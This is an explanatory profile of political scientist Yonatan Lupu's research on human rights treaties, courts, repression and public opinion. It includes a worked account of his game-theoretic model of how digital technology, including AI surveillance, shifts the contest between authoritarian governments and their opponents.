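# Yonatan Lupu: career and research on human rights, repression and digital technology

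## Career, training and research subjects

Yonatan Lupu is a political scientist at George Washington University in Washington, DC, who studies international law, human rights and state repression. He practised law for six years before becoming an academic. Much of his published work is about whether treaties, courts, legislatures and the prospect of protest restrain governments from abusing the people they rule. Since 2020 he has also published on hate speech and opposition to vaccines on social media.

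Lupu's work is relevant to AI mainly because of one article; he is not an AI researcher. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) presents a mathematical model of the contest between an authoritarian government and an opposition group when new technology makes action easier for both. *International Organization* published it online on 9 February 2021. The article uses "digital technology" to mean communication technology in general, that is, methods, systems and devices for storing, sending and retrieving information. One example is facial recognition, which helps a government watch its opponents and may do little for them. *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (Dragu and Lupu, 2022), a summary for general readers, gives artificial intelligence and mobile apps as examples of digital technology. Neither text covers AI in much more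 detail.

Dragu and Lupu's article is still relevant to people who worry about AI and human rights, many of whom are concerned about cheap surveillance. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) traced the development and use of six AI systems, including licence plate cameras in the United States and a policing platform in China. They argue that AI sharply cuts the cost and labour of surveillance and helps governments act against opponents before those opponents mobilize. They call this "anticipatory repression", which is very close to what Dragu and Lupu call preventive repression. But Sania and colleagues do not cite Dragu and Lupu, and they take the point about cost from other research. Three of their six systems come from the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, whereas the government in Dragu and Lupu's model is authoritarian. Applying the model to AI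 is therefore a reasonable inference by readers, but Lupu has not tested it.

### Education, law practice and university posts

Lupu earned a bachelor's degree in economics and government from Georgetown University in 1999 and a J.D. from Georgetown University Law Center in 2002. From 2002 to 2008 he was an associate at the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman in Washington. These dates, and most of those that follow, come from his CV, last updated on 4 July 2020.

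He then trained as a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, where he held a fellowship from 2007 to 2011 and earned an M.A. in 2009 and a Ph.D. in 2012. While there, he took three outside courses in research methods. One, at Syracuse University in 2010, covered qualitative and mixed methods. The other two, both in 2011, covered research design for causal inference (working out whether one thing caused another) and testing formal theories against data. He later used most of these methods.

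After a postdoctoral year at Princeton University's Niehaus Center for Globalization and Governance, Lupu joined George Washington University as an assistant professor in 2013 and became an associate professor in 2018. From 2015 to 2018 he held an affiliated fellowship at the University of Copenhagen's law faculty. An undated George Washington University staff page lists him as associate professor of political science and international affairs. The latest dated evidence that he works there is the byline of *The Laws of War and Public Support for Foreign Combatants* (Lupu and Wallace, October 2024).

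His undergraduate courses include constitutional law, public international law and a seminar on conflict and commerce. He has taught graduate students network analysis, a set of methods for studying who is connected to whom, and a course on how domestic politics shapes international relations. By mid-2020 he had chaired one completed doctoral committee and sat on five others.

The National Science Foundation has funded Lupu's work three times. The first was a $12,000 dissertation grant in 2011. From 2016 to 2019, he was principal investigator on a $140,151 grant to study violence, non-violence and the effects of human rights law. The third grant, $85,427 for 2020 and 2021, paid for research on vulnerable populations and online information during the COVID-19 pandemic. The *RAPID* entry in Pandemic PACT's database of epidemic research grants lists the same amount and names Lupu as principal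 investigator.

Lupu's paper on how national courts enforce human rights agreements won the Stuart A. Bremer Award for the best graduate student paper of 2011 at the Peace Science Society's conference. Nine years later he chaired the award committee. In 2016 an article on repression that he wrote with Tiberiu Dragu won the best paper award from the human rights section of the American Political Science Association. His university named him an Early Career Scholar in 2018.

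### From law reviews to online hate

Lupu's first publications were articles in American law reviews, on fairly varied subjects. In 2001 he wrote about international law and the waters of the Euphrates and Tigris, and in 2003, with Clay Risen, about lawsuits against foreign states in American courts. In 2004 he examined whether the Wiretap Act, the US statute on intercepting communications, might protect people whose web activity was being monitored. In 2006 he assessed proposals to reform the United Nations Charter.

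The 2004 article covers a similar subject to the later work on digital surveillance, but it addresses a legal question, namely what protection an existing statute gives. Sixteen years later, Dragu and Lupu examined what a government with few legal limits would do if surveillance became cheap.

Lupu's first research as a political scientist was on treaties and courts. In a 2012 article, he and Erik Voeten, a political scientist at Georgetown University, mapped how the European Court of Human Rights cites its own earlier judgments. He then published several studies on why states sign human rights agreements and whether signing changes what they do. In 2019 he returned to research on courts, working with Pierre-Hugues Verdier and Mila Versteeg, both law professors at the University of Virginia, to study how national judges use human rights treaties when interpreting domestic law.

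Some of his early work was about war and peace rather than human rights. With Erik Gartzke he argued that the First World War was not a failure of economic interdependence, and with other co-authors he studied trading communities, nonaggression pacts and the network of intergovernmental organizations as causes of peace. Network analysis is probably the most lasting part of that work, since he used it again when he began studying social media.

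Lupu's treaty studies already dealt with repression, which the treaties forbid. By 2018 he was studying it as a subject in its own right. That year he published an article with Zachary Jones on which kinds of political regime see the most violence. He also published the prize-winning article with Dragu, a political scientist at New York University who uses game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does. In July 2020 Lupu and Dragu had another paper under review, "Does Technology Undermine Authoritarian Governments?", which looks like an earlier version of the 2021 article.

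Lupu's work on treaties and his work on technology both consider what makes repression harder or easier for governments. Dragu and Lupu point out that scholars often argue that constitutions and international law make repression harder, while their own model assumes that technology makes it easier. The technology article grew out of a decade of Lupu's research on legal restraint.

Geoffrey Wallace, a political scientist at the University of Washington, was Lupu's partner on the 2016 grant. Together they have run survey experiments, which give randomly chosen groups different versions of a scenario and compare their answers. Their 2019 article combined the subjects of law and repression. It covered how the public judges a government that breaks human rights law, and whether it matters if the opposition was violent. The 2024 article is about the laws of war. Lupu had already listed it as work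 in progress in 2020, under almost the same title, so it is weak evidence of any change of direction since then.

Neil Johnson, a physicist at George Washington University, brought Lupu into a different kind of research. The university's fund for cross-disciplinary work gave the two $37,475 for 2019 and 2020 and $43,346 for the year after. In 2020 Johnson's team, with Lupu as one of ten authors, published a study in *Nature* of how supporters and opponents of vaccination compete online. Lupu then led the writing of a larger study, *Offline events and online hate* (Lupu, Sear and colleagues, 2023), which followed seven types of hate speech across six platforms. The harm it examines comes largely from private people rather than from governments, the focus of his other work.

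Human rights scholars became more pessimistic over the same years. In *Authoritarianism, Global Politics, and the Future of Human Rights*, Cordell and Dukalskis (2025) write that scholars in the 1990s and 2000s stressed the power of international human rights to transform politics, and argue that rising authoritarian power now poses a major challenge to the whole system. Lupu's publications fit this shift loosely at best, since he was still publishing on human rights law in 2019 and on the laws of war in 2024.

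### Human rights treaties and the forms of repression

In a human rights treaty, states promise one another to treat the people under their own rule in certain ways, for example not to torture them. A state that breaks a trade agreement hurts its partners, and they can retaliate. But when a state tortures its own citizens, the other signatories lose little and have little reason to act. Much of the pressure to keep the promise therefore has to come from inside the country if the treaty is to have any force. This is why Lupu has repeatedly studied national courts, legislatures and public opinion in his work on treaties.

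Repression is coercive action by a government against people in its territory to deter or punish challenges to its power. Scholars of human rights have mostly studied reactive repression, which targets dissent that has already mobilized, as when soldiers fire on a crowd or police round up marchers. Preventive repression stops opponents from organizing at all, usually through surveillance and censorship. Dragu and Lupu trace the practice to Napoleon's secret police under Joseph Fouché, and cite a phrase associated with Alfredo Stroessner, the dictator of Paraguay, about nipping opposition "in the bud".

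Preventive and reactive repression differ in timing and purpose, but may use the same tactic. Detaining an organizer the night before a march to stop it is preventive, while detaining the same person the day after the march for leading it is reactive. Dragu and Lupu acknowledge this overlap in their 2022 summary and claim only that prevention usually involves less violent methods.

Prevention requires a government to collect information and act on it, pay the officials who do the work, and accept the risk that they will do it badly or disloyally. Listening to every landline call in a country would take an enormous staff. Searching messages already in digital form, on a system the government controls, takes far fewer people, which is why technology matters to the argument.

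Physical integrity rights are rights against violent abuse by the state, such as torture, killing and disappearance (secret detention or killing that the state refuses to acknowledge). They do not cover other forms of repression, such as newspaper censorship, which violates freedom of speech, or phone tapping, which violates privacy. Lupu's 2019 article with Kevin Cope and Charles Crabtree is titled "Beyond Physical Integrity".

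The distinction matters when reading human rights statistics. Suppose a country's police shot fifty protesters last year and none this year. The government may have come to respect the right to life, or it may have become so good at preventing protests that nobody managed to hold one. The count of killings would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher would also need to know about surveillance, censorship and the protests that never took place, which are very hard to observe.

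### Three kinds of evidence

Lupu uses statistics and experiments to study human rights law. Researchers can use data from many countries over many years to test whether governments behaved differently after joining a treaty. However, states that join may already differ from those that do not, so a plain comparison can misstate the treaty's effect. This is known as the selection problem. For example, a government that had already given up torture could sign a ban on it without changing what it does. Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a scenario. They can show whether learning that an act is illegal changes what people think of it, but they measure respondents' disapproval rather than a government's decision to stop.

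Lupu's work with Dragu on technology uses game theory to examine what follows if a government and its opponents each want power, each anticipates what the other will do, and technology lowers their costs. Because the argument is mathematical, nobody can leave out one side's response to the other unnoticed. But a proof cannot show that a real government resembles the one in the model. The article uses Egypt, China and other countries as illustrations and leaves the testing to later research.

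Lupu and Johnson's team observe social media behaviour on a very large scale. In the 2023 study, Lupu and colleagues used machine learning, software that learns from labelled examples, to sort posts by type of hate speech, and then looked at what happened around events such as protests and elections. They found that hate speech often rose after such events, including types with little apparent connection to them. The data can show what people posted, on which platforms and when, but it is harder to establish whether an election caused a given rise, because nobody can observe the same week without the election.

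## Statistical studies and survey experiments on human rights law

Most countries have joined human rights treaties, and most governments violate human rights. Lupu (2015) acknowledged in *Legislative Veto Players and the Effects of International Human Rights Agreements* that this makes scepticism about the treaties understandable. But it does not settle whether treaties work, because a treaty works if a government that joined behaves better than it would have otherwise, and nobody can observe how it would have behaved if it had not joined.

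### The selection problem in numbers

A treaty against torture can appear to work even if it has no effect, when governments that torture less are more likely to join. In a hypothetical group of 100 governments, 50 are mild and 50 are harsh. In any year, 10% of the mild governments and 50% of the harsh ones torture, whether or not they have joined the treaty. If 40 mild governments and 10 harsh ones join, 9 of the 50 members will torture (4 mild, 5 harsh), compared with 21 of the 50 non-members (1 mild, 20 harsh). A researcher who simply compared the two groups would wrongly attribute the difference of 24 percentage points (18% against 42%) to the treaty. Comparing mild members with mild non-members, and harsh members with harsh non-members, would show no difference.

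The error can also go in the opposite direction. If 40 harsh governments and 10 mild ones join, the figures swap, and the same ineffective treaty seems to cause torture. This is a realistic concern for dictatorships, because Hollyer and Rosendorff (2010) argue in *Do Human Rights Agreements Prolong the Tenure of Autocratic Ratifiers?* that the worst offenders among autocracies join more often and that joining does little to reduce their abuses. They then ask whether autocrats who ratify last longer in office. They have to consider selection there too, since the rulers who sign may be those who would have survived anyway.

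Researchers can adjust for a country's wealth, population or level of democracy, but their data don't record its government's intentions, which drive both the decision to sign a treaty and later conduct. In *Guest Post by Yon Lupu*, Lupu framed the puzzle with a famous remark by the international lawyer Louis Henkin that almost all nations observe almost all of their obligations almost all of the time. They may do so because the law changed their behaviour, or because they mostly sign treaties that require what they were going to do anyway.

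### Estimating what states want from treaties

In *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment*, Lupu (2013) proposed using a state's whole record of joining and not joining treaties, on every subject, to infer what it wants from international agreements. Lupu used that record to estimate how likely each state was to join a given human rights treaty, and then compared states that were about equally likely to join.

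The first step borrows a method that political scientists developed for votes in the US Congress. They place each legislator at a point on a map, called an ideal point, so that legislators who vote alike sit close together. Lupu put states in the place of legislators and treaties in the place of bills, and counted joining as a "yes" vote. Suppose the map is a single line from 0 to 10, and that for one treaty the position of joining is 8 and the position of staying out is 4. A state prefers whichever is nearer, so the dividing line is 6. A state at 9 will very probably join, a state at 2 very probably won't, and a state at 6 could go either way. In general:

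probability that state *i* joins treaty *j* = *F*(value to *i* of joining *j* − value to *i* of staying out)

Here each value falls with distance from the state's ideal point, and *F* converts the difference between the two values into a probability between 0 and 1, which is one half when they are equal. The positions are not known in advance, so a computer searches for the set of positions, for all states and treaties together, that best reproduces the record of which states joined which treaties.

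The second step is propensity-score matching. The propensity score is the estimated probability that a state would join the treaty, based here on its treaty preferences as well as more usual facts about the country. The researcher pairs each state that joined with one that did not but had a similar score. If both had a 60% chance of joining, they can be compared roughly as if chance had decided which one joined. The estimated effect of the treaty is the average difference in later human rights practice across all the pairs.

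Lupu studied the effects of joining three human rights treaties. Joining the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women improved respect for women's rights. Lupu found no significant effect, positive or negative, from joining the Convention against Torture or the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a broad treaty that covers both violent abuse and freedoms such as speech.

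Finding no significant harm was itself new, since earlier statistical work had suggested that states sometimes behave worse after joining human rights treaties. One blogger had cited that work in comparing the treaties to virginity pledges. After reading Lupu's article, the same blogger wrote in a Duck of Minerva post, *Human Rights Treaties are Like Virginity Pledges, Part Deux*, that the earlier conclusion was overstated. That seems right. If harsh governments are more willing to sign than they appear, a comparison that ignores their preferences will make the treaty seem to cause abuses that would have happened anyway. However, the two null results are weaker evidence than they may sound, because the treaties could have effects too small for the data to detect.

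How far the matching can be trusted depends on what the estimates of states' treaty preferences measure. In a later study, *Why Do States Join Some Universal Treaties but Not Others?* (2016), Lupu found that economics, and trade in particular, was the clearest and most consistent predictor of these preferences. This confirms that the estimates capture something real and stable about states. But two governments that are equally willing to join trade agreements may have very different plans for their prisoners, and matching them on that willingness would leave the selection problem partly in place. The 2013 method partly addresses this by estimating preferences for particular types of treaty as well as for cooperation in general, but it cannot rule out that a government's private plans differ from its treaty record.

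*Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* points out a second difficulty, which is that almost every state has now ratified the major agreements and most are also bound by overlapping domestic and international obligations. Matching requires non-members that resemble the members. When only a handful of states remain outside a treaty, and those are mostly unusual, there are few suitable matches. The essay concludes that scholars should use experiments where they can, which is roughly what Lupu did next.

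In 2016, Lupu and Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, used estimated treaty preferences to study the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after accounting for the possibility, suspected by many scholars, that the treaty mainly attracts states with no interest in them. The method therefore does not automatically lead to the conclusion that treaties are ineffective.

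### Courts and the cost of evidence

A treaty's average effect across all members can hide the fact that it works in some countries, or for some rights, and not in others. In *Best Evidence*, another article from 2013, Lupu looks for such differences. He agrees with earlier scholars that independent national courts can make a treaty effective, because judges who do not fear the government can enforce it. But judges also need evidence, which is much easier to find for some abuses than for others.

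Lupu distinguishes between how hard it is to produce evidence that a court will admit and how strong that evidence must be for the case to succeed. Both obstacles are greater for physical integrity violations such as torture. When a government closes a newspaper or bans a rally, there is usually a dated order and many witnesses, whereas torture happens in a cell, where only the victim and the torturers could testify.

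As a hypothetical example, suppose a government gains 20 from an abuse and loses 50 if a court rules against it. If the victim has a 60% chance of proving the case, the expected penalty is 30, so the abuse is not worth committing. If the chance is 5%, the expected penalty is 2.5, and even a perfectly independent court would not deter the government.

Lupu tested this on the ICCPR because it covers both kinds of right. Where courts were independent, governments that ratified the treaty came to show more respect for the freedoms of speech, assembly, association and religion. Lupu found no matching improvement in respect for physical integrity rights. This fits the 2013 result on the Convention against Torture, which deals with perhaps the hardest abuse to prove. It may also fit the result on women's rights, since much discrimination is written into publicly available laws, but this is a guess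 that Lupu did not test.

Lupu's argument implies that courts can stop some forms of preventive repression, such as censorship by decree, because they leave written evidence. Courts would struggle to stop others, such as secret surveillance, for lack of that evidence, just as they struggle to stop torture.

Selection is a serious objection to any study of this type, because governments that join a treaty may already intend to comply. In *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violation*, Powell and Staton argue that governments decide whether to join and whether to comply together, with their own courts in mind, and that researchers should model the two as one choice. A government that intends to keep torturing, and knows its judges are effective, has good reason to stay out of the Convention against Torture. The members with strong courts would then be mostly governments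 that already intended to comply, and researchers would credit the courts for their behavior. This objection applies to Lupu's results on freedom of speech. Selection is a weaker explanation for the contrast between rights, because a government joins the ICCPR as a whole. To attribute the improvement to selection, one would have to explain why the governments that joined intended to stop censoring newspapers but not to stop beating prisoners.

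Lupu returned to the subject of national courts in 2019 with Pierre-Hugues Verdier and Mila Versteeg. "The Strength of Weak Review" compares two ways courts can give effect to a treaty, which PoliSciData's *How Interpretive Canons Shape Human Rights Treaty Enforcement in National Courts* summarizes. Under "direct effect", judges apply the treaty itself and may disregard a domestic law that conflicts with it. Under an "interpretive canon", judges must read domestic law, as far as they can, in a way that agrees with the treaty. Lupu, Verdier and Versteeg concluded that the interpretive canon works better, even though it is the more modest tool. A judge who strikes down a statute openly confronts the government and may lose. Reading the statute generously achieves much the same result and gives the government less to attack.

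Lupu's earlier study with Erik Voeten of the European Court of Human Rights also concerns how judges protect their authority. The court depends on national judges to carry out its rulings. Lupu and Voeten treated each judgment as a point in a network and each citation of an earlier judgment as a link. They found that the court chooses precedents by legal issue rather than by country, so a ruling in a case against Turkey may well rely on one against France. The court also grounds its rulings more carefully in past cases when persuading national judges matters most. One would expect both patterns from a court trying to persuade national judges, but citations alone cannot show whether any were persuaded.

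### Legislatures

Lupu's 2015 article examines parliaments rather than judges. A "veto player" is a person or body whose agreement a government needs to change the law, such as an opposition-controlled second chamber. Lupu distinguishes formal repression, in which a leader passes a law that bans a party or licenses the press, from extralegal repression, such as sending men to seize opponents at night.

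Veto players block the legal route by withholding consent. The leader can still go outside the law, but must then spend resources on concealment and risk severe penalties if the abuses are discovered. In a country that has joined a treaty, the opposition in the legislature can also point to the state's promise and use its other powers to make illegal abuses harder and riskier.

If this is right, a treaty should do more good where there are more veto players. Lupu found that it did, using a research design meant to account for how states choose which treaties to join. This finding is in slight tension with the one on courts, because on Lupu's account judges can do almost nothing about hidden violence, while legislators can discourage it at least somewhat. One possible explanation is that a legislature can hold a hearing on a suspicion, without the proof a court would need.

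Countries with many veto players also differ from others in press freedom, how often leaders lose elections, and much else. Matching on treaty preferences helps account for which countries join, but it does less to show that veto players, rather than one of these other differences, made the treaty effective.

Conrad and Ritter (2019) reached a more hopeful conclusion about treaties in *Contentious Compliance*. They used formal models to work out how a treaty affects a government and its opponents at the same time, and found that treaties reduce government violations and also affect dissent. The effect on dissent makes all the results above harder to interpret. If a treaty encourages people to protest, the government has more protesters to repress, so a researcher who only counts abuses could see no change even if the treaty made the government more restrained towards each protester. Lupu's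 null results on torture and Conrad and Ritter's positive results therefore do not flatly contradict each other, though they have different implications for policymakers.

### Is there more violence in the middle?

A long line of research suggested that abuse does not fall steadily as countries become more democratic, even though one might expect courts and legislatures to restrain governments. Hegre, Gates and colleagues (2001), in *Toward a Democratic Civil Peace?*, studied civil wars from 1816 to 1992 and found few in coherent democracies or harshly authoritarian states, while the regimes in between were the most prone to conflict. The usual explanation is that such regimes leave opponents enough room to organize but too little hope of winning peacefully. Scholars then looked for the same pattern in terrorism and repression. By the time Jones and Lupu (2018) took up the question in *Is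 There More Violence in the Middle?*, more than 100 studies had produced conflicting results.

Jones and Lupu blamed the methods of existing studies, which assumed the shape of the curve before looking at the data, even though the hypothesis is about that shape. Suppose five regimes, running from full autocracy to full democracy, have 10, 10, 10, 6 and 2 abuses. Abuse stays level and then falls. A researcher who fits a parabola to these numbers gets values of roughly 9.9, 10.5, 9.3, 6.5 and 1.9, which rise before they fall only because of the parabola's shape. Other researchers avoided this problem by sorting countries into three categories, but their results depend on where the middle category begins and ends, and nobody had a principled way to decide that.

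Jones and Lupu instead used a method similar to a random forest. A computer repeatedly splits the data into groups, each time choosing the variable and cut-off that best separate more violent cases from less violent ones. One such "tree" is unreliable, so the computer builds many from random samples of the data and averages their predictions. The researcher can then vary the regime score and see whether predicted violence rises and then falls, moves in one direction, changes abruptly or stays flat, without assuming any of these patterns in advance.

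They found the most consistent support for the hump in minor civil conflict and no support for it in repression, which undercuts the idea that half-democracies are the worst abusers of their own people. The findings concern prediction rather than cause, so they do not establish whether a country sliding from democracy towards half-democracy will suffer civil conflict.

A flexible method can't repair a bad measure, however. *Polity*, the index most of this research relies on, scores regimes partly by whether political competition is factional, and its coding rules describe factionalism as often violent and sometimes taking the form of civil war. *The effect of political regime on civil war* reports that the link between middling regimes and civil war disappears when those components are removed from the index. A random forest trained on the original index would reproduce its flaw. Researchers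 also disagree about whether terrorism peaks in middling regimes. *Regime Types and Terrorism* finds that it does, and suggests that earlier studies disagreed because they covered different countries. A sample full of strong democracies shows only the fall in terrorism after the peak, while a sample full of weak ones shows only the rise before it.

### What the public will approve of

All of Lupu's mechanisms eventually depend on people within the country caring about violations. Judges and legislators take risks when they confront a leader, and they are more likely to do so if the public supports them. In *Violence, Nonviolence, and the Effects of International Human Rights Law*, Lupu and Wallace (2019) used survey experiments in India, Israel and Argentina to study when the public would do so. They varied what the opposition did, how the government responded, and whether respondents learned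 that the government's action broke international law.

Violence by the opposition raised support for repression in all three countries. The effect of international law was much less consistent, though people in India approved of their government less when they learned it had violated that law.

The first result is useful to opposition movements, which seem to lose sympathy almost anywhere when they throw stones. It also gives governments a reason to make peaceful opponents look violent, or to provoke them into violence. The second result is a problem for the theory that treaties work through public opinion. If citizens in some countries don't mind that the law was broken, their leaders have little to fear from breaking it.

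Random assignment makes it possible to attribute the differences in approval to what respondents read. But people who disapprove on a questionnaire may never protest, vote differently or write a letter, and a leader who is secure in office may not care. Respondents also read as established fact that the government broke the law, while citizens outside the experiments hear this only alongside denials and competing accounts. The effect could be much smaller among people who trust their government's account.

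Lupu and Wallace's mixed result seems at odds with a later replication of a 2013 experiment by Wallace. He had described torture to American respondents as a way to get information from captured combatants, and told some of them, chosen at random, that it violates international law. Those respondents supported torture less. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States* repeated this and three other well-known experiments in seven democracies, including India and Israel, and found that the results held up well across them. So international law seems to influence both Israelis and Indians when the question is about torturing prisoners of war. The country matters more when the question is about their own government facing an opposition at home, perhaps because people have firmer loyalties in domestic disputes that a mention of international law does little to change.

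Lupu and Wallace have also used experiments to study opinion about war. By 2020 they had written a study of targeting and public opinion in Ukraine. Their 2024 article starts from earlier evidence that armed groups and governments are more likely to obey the laws of war when they want foreign support. Explaining compliance this way assumes that people in the supporting countries prefer fighters who comply. Lupu and Wallace tested this assumption on the publics of great power democracies, varying whether each side in a foreign conflict obeyed the law. They also tested whether it mattered if the government fighting was a democracy or an autocracy. The reasons behind people's answers differed between countries, as the effect of the law had in the 2019 study.

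## Game theory on digital technology and repression

Dragu and Lupu (2018), in *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame*, modelled a leader whose opponents have grown strong enough to threaten the regime and who depends on agents to repress them. Each agent's best choice between obeying and refusing depends on what the others do. If a leader orders ten commanders to fire on a crowd, a surviving regime will probably punish a commander who refuses while the other nine obey, and the next regime may try one who obeys while the other nine refuse. Each commander therefore wants to do what the rest do, and a leader who thinks the commanders expect one another to refuse is less likely to give the order.

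Dragu and Lupu call this the "logic of expectations" and treat it as a third restraint on leaders, alongside sanctions and moral norms. They find that it can restrain leaders most in regimes between autocracy and democracy, and suggest that this may help explain why legal rules could work especially well there. For example, a widely known ban on shooting protesters might give each commander a reason to expect the others to refuse orders to shoot. But the same logic can help the leader, because commanders who expect the others to obey will tend to obey too.

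### The contest before the protest

A government that stops its opponents from organizing doesn't have to test whether its commanders would fire on them. Dragu and Lupu modeled this earlier stage in their 2021 article on digital technology. In the model, an authoritarian government chooses how much effort, *r*, to put into preventive repression, and an opposition group chooses how much effort, *p*, to put into mobilizing dissent. They choose at the same time. The level of digital technology is *t*.

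*S*(*r*) is the probability that the government stops the group from organizing. *G*(*p*) is the probability that the group brings down the government if it does organize. The government falls only if prevention fails and the group then succeeds, so the chance of downfall is [1 − *S*(*r*)] × *G*(*p*). If the government has a 60% chance of stopping the group from organizing, and the group has a 50% chance of winning once organized, the government has a 20% chance of falling.

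Holding power is worth 1 to either side and being out of power is worth 0. Both pay for their effort:

government's payoff = 1 − *G*(*p*)[1 − *S*(*r*)] − government's cost

opposition's payoff = *G*(*p*)[1 − *S*(*r*)] − opposition's cost

Each extra unit of effort is harder than the last, and better technology makes every unit easier. Dragu and Lupu call this reduction in difficulty the mobilization effect for the opposition and the preventive control effect for the government.

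The government represses more when it expects more dissent, while the opposition does less when it expects more repression. If the opposition would have an 80% chance of winning once organized, a government that raises its chance of stopping it by 10 percentage points cuts its own risk of falling by 8 points. If the opposition would have only a 10% chance, the same repression cuts the risk by 1 point. The opposition's effort is wasted if the government stops the group first. Raising its chance of winning once organized by 10 points therefore adds 9 points to its overall chance of victory when the government has a 10% chance of stopping the group, but only 1 point when the government has a 90% chance.

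Dragu and Lupu then prove that the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side would gain by changing its own choice alone. This lets them work out how the equilibrium changes as technology improves.

### When technology helps both sides, or only one

When technology helps both sides, the government always represses more, because repression is easier and because it expects the opposition to find organizing easier. The opposition may organize more or less, because organizing is easier but it also expects more repression.

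If technology helps only the opposition, both dissent and repression increase. This is the article's most surprising result, because a tool useful only to dissidents still leads to more surveillance and censorship. If technology helps only the government, repression increases, dissent decreases, and the government becomes less likely to fall. In all three cases, the government becomes more likely to stop the opposition before it can organize.

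Dragu and Lupu illustrate this with simple formulas. They set *S*(*r*) = *r* and *G*(*p*) = *p*, and make the costs *r*²/2*t* for the government and *p*²/2*t* for the opposition. The government's best choice is then *r* = *tp* and the opposition's is *p* = *t*(1 − *r*). Solving the two equations together gives:

*r*\* = *t*²/(1 + *t*²)

*p*\* = *t*/(1 + *t*²)

chance of downfall = *t*/(1 + *t*²)²

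The asterisks mark equilibrium values. These formulas give the following results at four levels of technology:

| Technology *t* | Repression *r*\* | Dissent *p*\* | Chance of downfall | Government's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| 0.577 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.76 |

The government's chance of downfall peaks at *t* = √(1/3), or about 0.577. Technological advances endanger the government before that point and protect it afterward, so optimists and pessimists about technology can both be right, at different times. Dragu and Lupu say the opposition reduces its effort beyond this peak, but by their own formulas its effort keeps rising until *t* = 1. Between 0.577 and 1, the government becomes safer even though the opposition tries harder, because repression grows faster than dissent. The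 mistake does not affect their general results.

The example also shows why researchers who study only visible protest movements can overestimate how much technology helps dissidents. As *t* rises from 0.25 to 1, an organized opposition group's chance of winning roughly doubles, from 24% to 50%. But the chance that a group manages to organize at all falls from 94% to 50%, so the overall chance of downfall rises only from 22% to 25%. Lupu's treaty research deals with a related problem, since the states that join a treaty are not a random sample either.

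When technology helps only the opposition, the government's chance of downfall is *t*/(1 + *t*)² according to the formulas, which falls from 25% at *t* = 1 to 19% at *t* = 3. The government's payoff still falls from 0.63 to 0.53, because it spends so much more on repression.

When technology helps only the government, the chance of downfall is 1/(1 + *t*)², which falls from 25% to 6% over the same range. This formula requires holding the opposition's cost fixed at *p*²/2. Dragu and Lupu mistakenly held the government's cost fixed instead in their October 2020 manuscript, but corrected the error in the published article.

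### What a dictator would allow

Governments can sometimes choose which technologies their people get. In the model, an authoritarian government always loses from a technology that helps only the opposition and always gains from one that helps only itself. Dragu and Lupu suggest WhatsApp as a possible example of the first kind, since it makes organizing easier but may give the government little that it could not already get from the phone network. Their example of the second kind is facial recognition.

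Dragu and Lupu infer that a technology probably helps a government stay in power if the government can block it but allows or even promotes it. This inference requires the government to judge the technology's effects correctly. Dragu and Lupu note in their 2022 summary that governments are sometimes slower than activists to learn how to use a new tool. Egypt's government under Hosni Mubarak was not very good at digital surveillance and censorship, and protesters who coordinated on social media helped to bring it down in 2011. The later government of Abdel Fattah el-Sisi built far-reaching internet surveillance, and has since built a new capital with 6,000 facial recognition cameras. CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, reports that the new capital is viewed as an attempt to prevent another uprising like the one in 2011.

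Dragu and Lupu also apply the model to two problems that scholars call dictator's dilemmas. Dictators may want economic growth to win popular support, but growth requires technology that their opponents can also use. Dictators also need to know how popular they are, but repression makes people hide their opinions. Augusto Pinochet, for example, lost a 1988 referendum on extending his rule in Chile that he had been confident of winning.

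Technology could ease both dilemmas if it supports the economy and lets people complain without letting them organize. Landline telephones don't do this well because listening to everybody's calls costs too much. Tightly controlled television is cheap to censor but tells the government little about public opinion. The internet in China comes closer because people can criticize at least some policies, which helps the government gauge its support, while censors remove posts that might lead to collective action. Dragu and Lupu think this may have let China's government escape both dilemmas "at least for a time".

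They also suggest reading *t* as the strength of legal constraints instead of technology. Laws are supposed to make repression harder, so stronger laws would reverse the results of the version in which technology helps only the government. Preventive repression would fall and dissent would rise, which fits Conrad and Ritter's research on treaties. In the example, moving from *t* = 3 back to *t* = 1 would cut repression from 0.75 to 0.50 and double the opposition's effort from 0.25 to 0.50. It would also raise the government's chance of falling from 6% to 25%, so an authoritarian government has a strong reason to make sure nobody can enforce such laws.

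### Evidence from AI surveillance

Much of the recent evidence on this subject concerns AI, about which Lupu has said very little. The 2021 article uses facial recognition as an example, and the 2022 summary mentions AI once, without specifying which side AI in particular favours. Lupu appears to have made no later public statement on AI and repression.

*AI-tocracy* (2023), a study of facial recognition in China by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, is the closest empirical match to the model. It found that local unrest led governments to buy more facial recognition technology, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The data covered 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*. Both findings fit the model, in which governments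 repress more when they expect dissent and repression then discourages it. But the study covers one country and a technology that mainly helps the government, which is the easiest case for Dragu and Lupu, and it doesn't test what happens when technology helps both sides.

Beraja and colleagues also found, as MIT News describes it, that government use of the technology boosts China's capacity to innovate as well as quelling dissent. Dragu and Lupu's model includes the effect of technology on repression but not this effect in the other direction. If a government's purchases also pay for better surveillance tools, repression could grow faster than the model implies.

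Other evidence from China looks less favourable to Dragu and Lupu's model. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* cites the China Dissent Monitor, whose count of public dissent kept rising as digital control deepened. Dragu and Lupu could reply that most protests in China are small and directed at local officials, whereas their model is about groups that might topple the regime. That is a fair reply, but it makes the model harder to test, because movements able to topple a regime are rare with or without surveillance.

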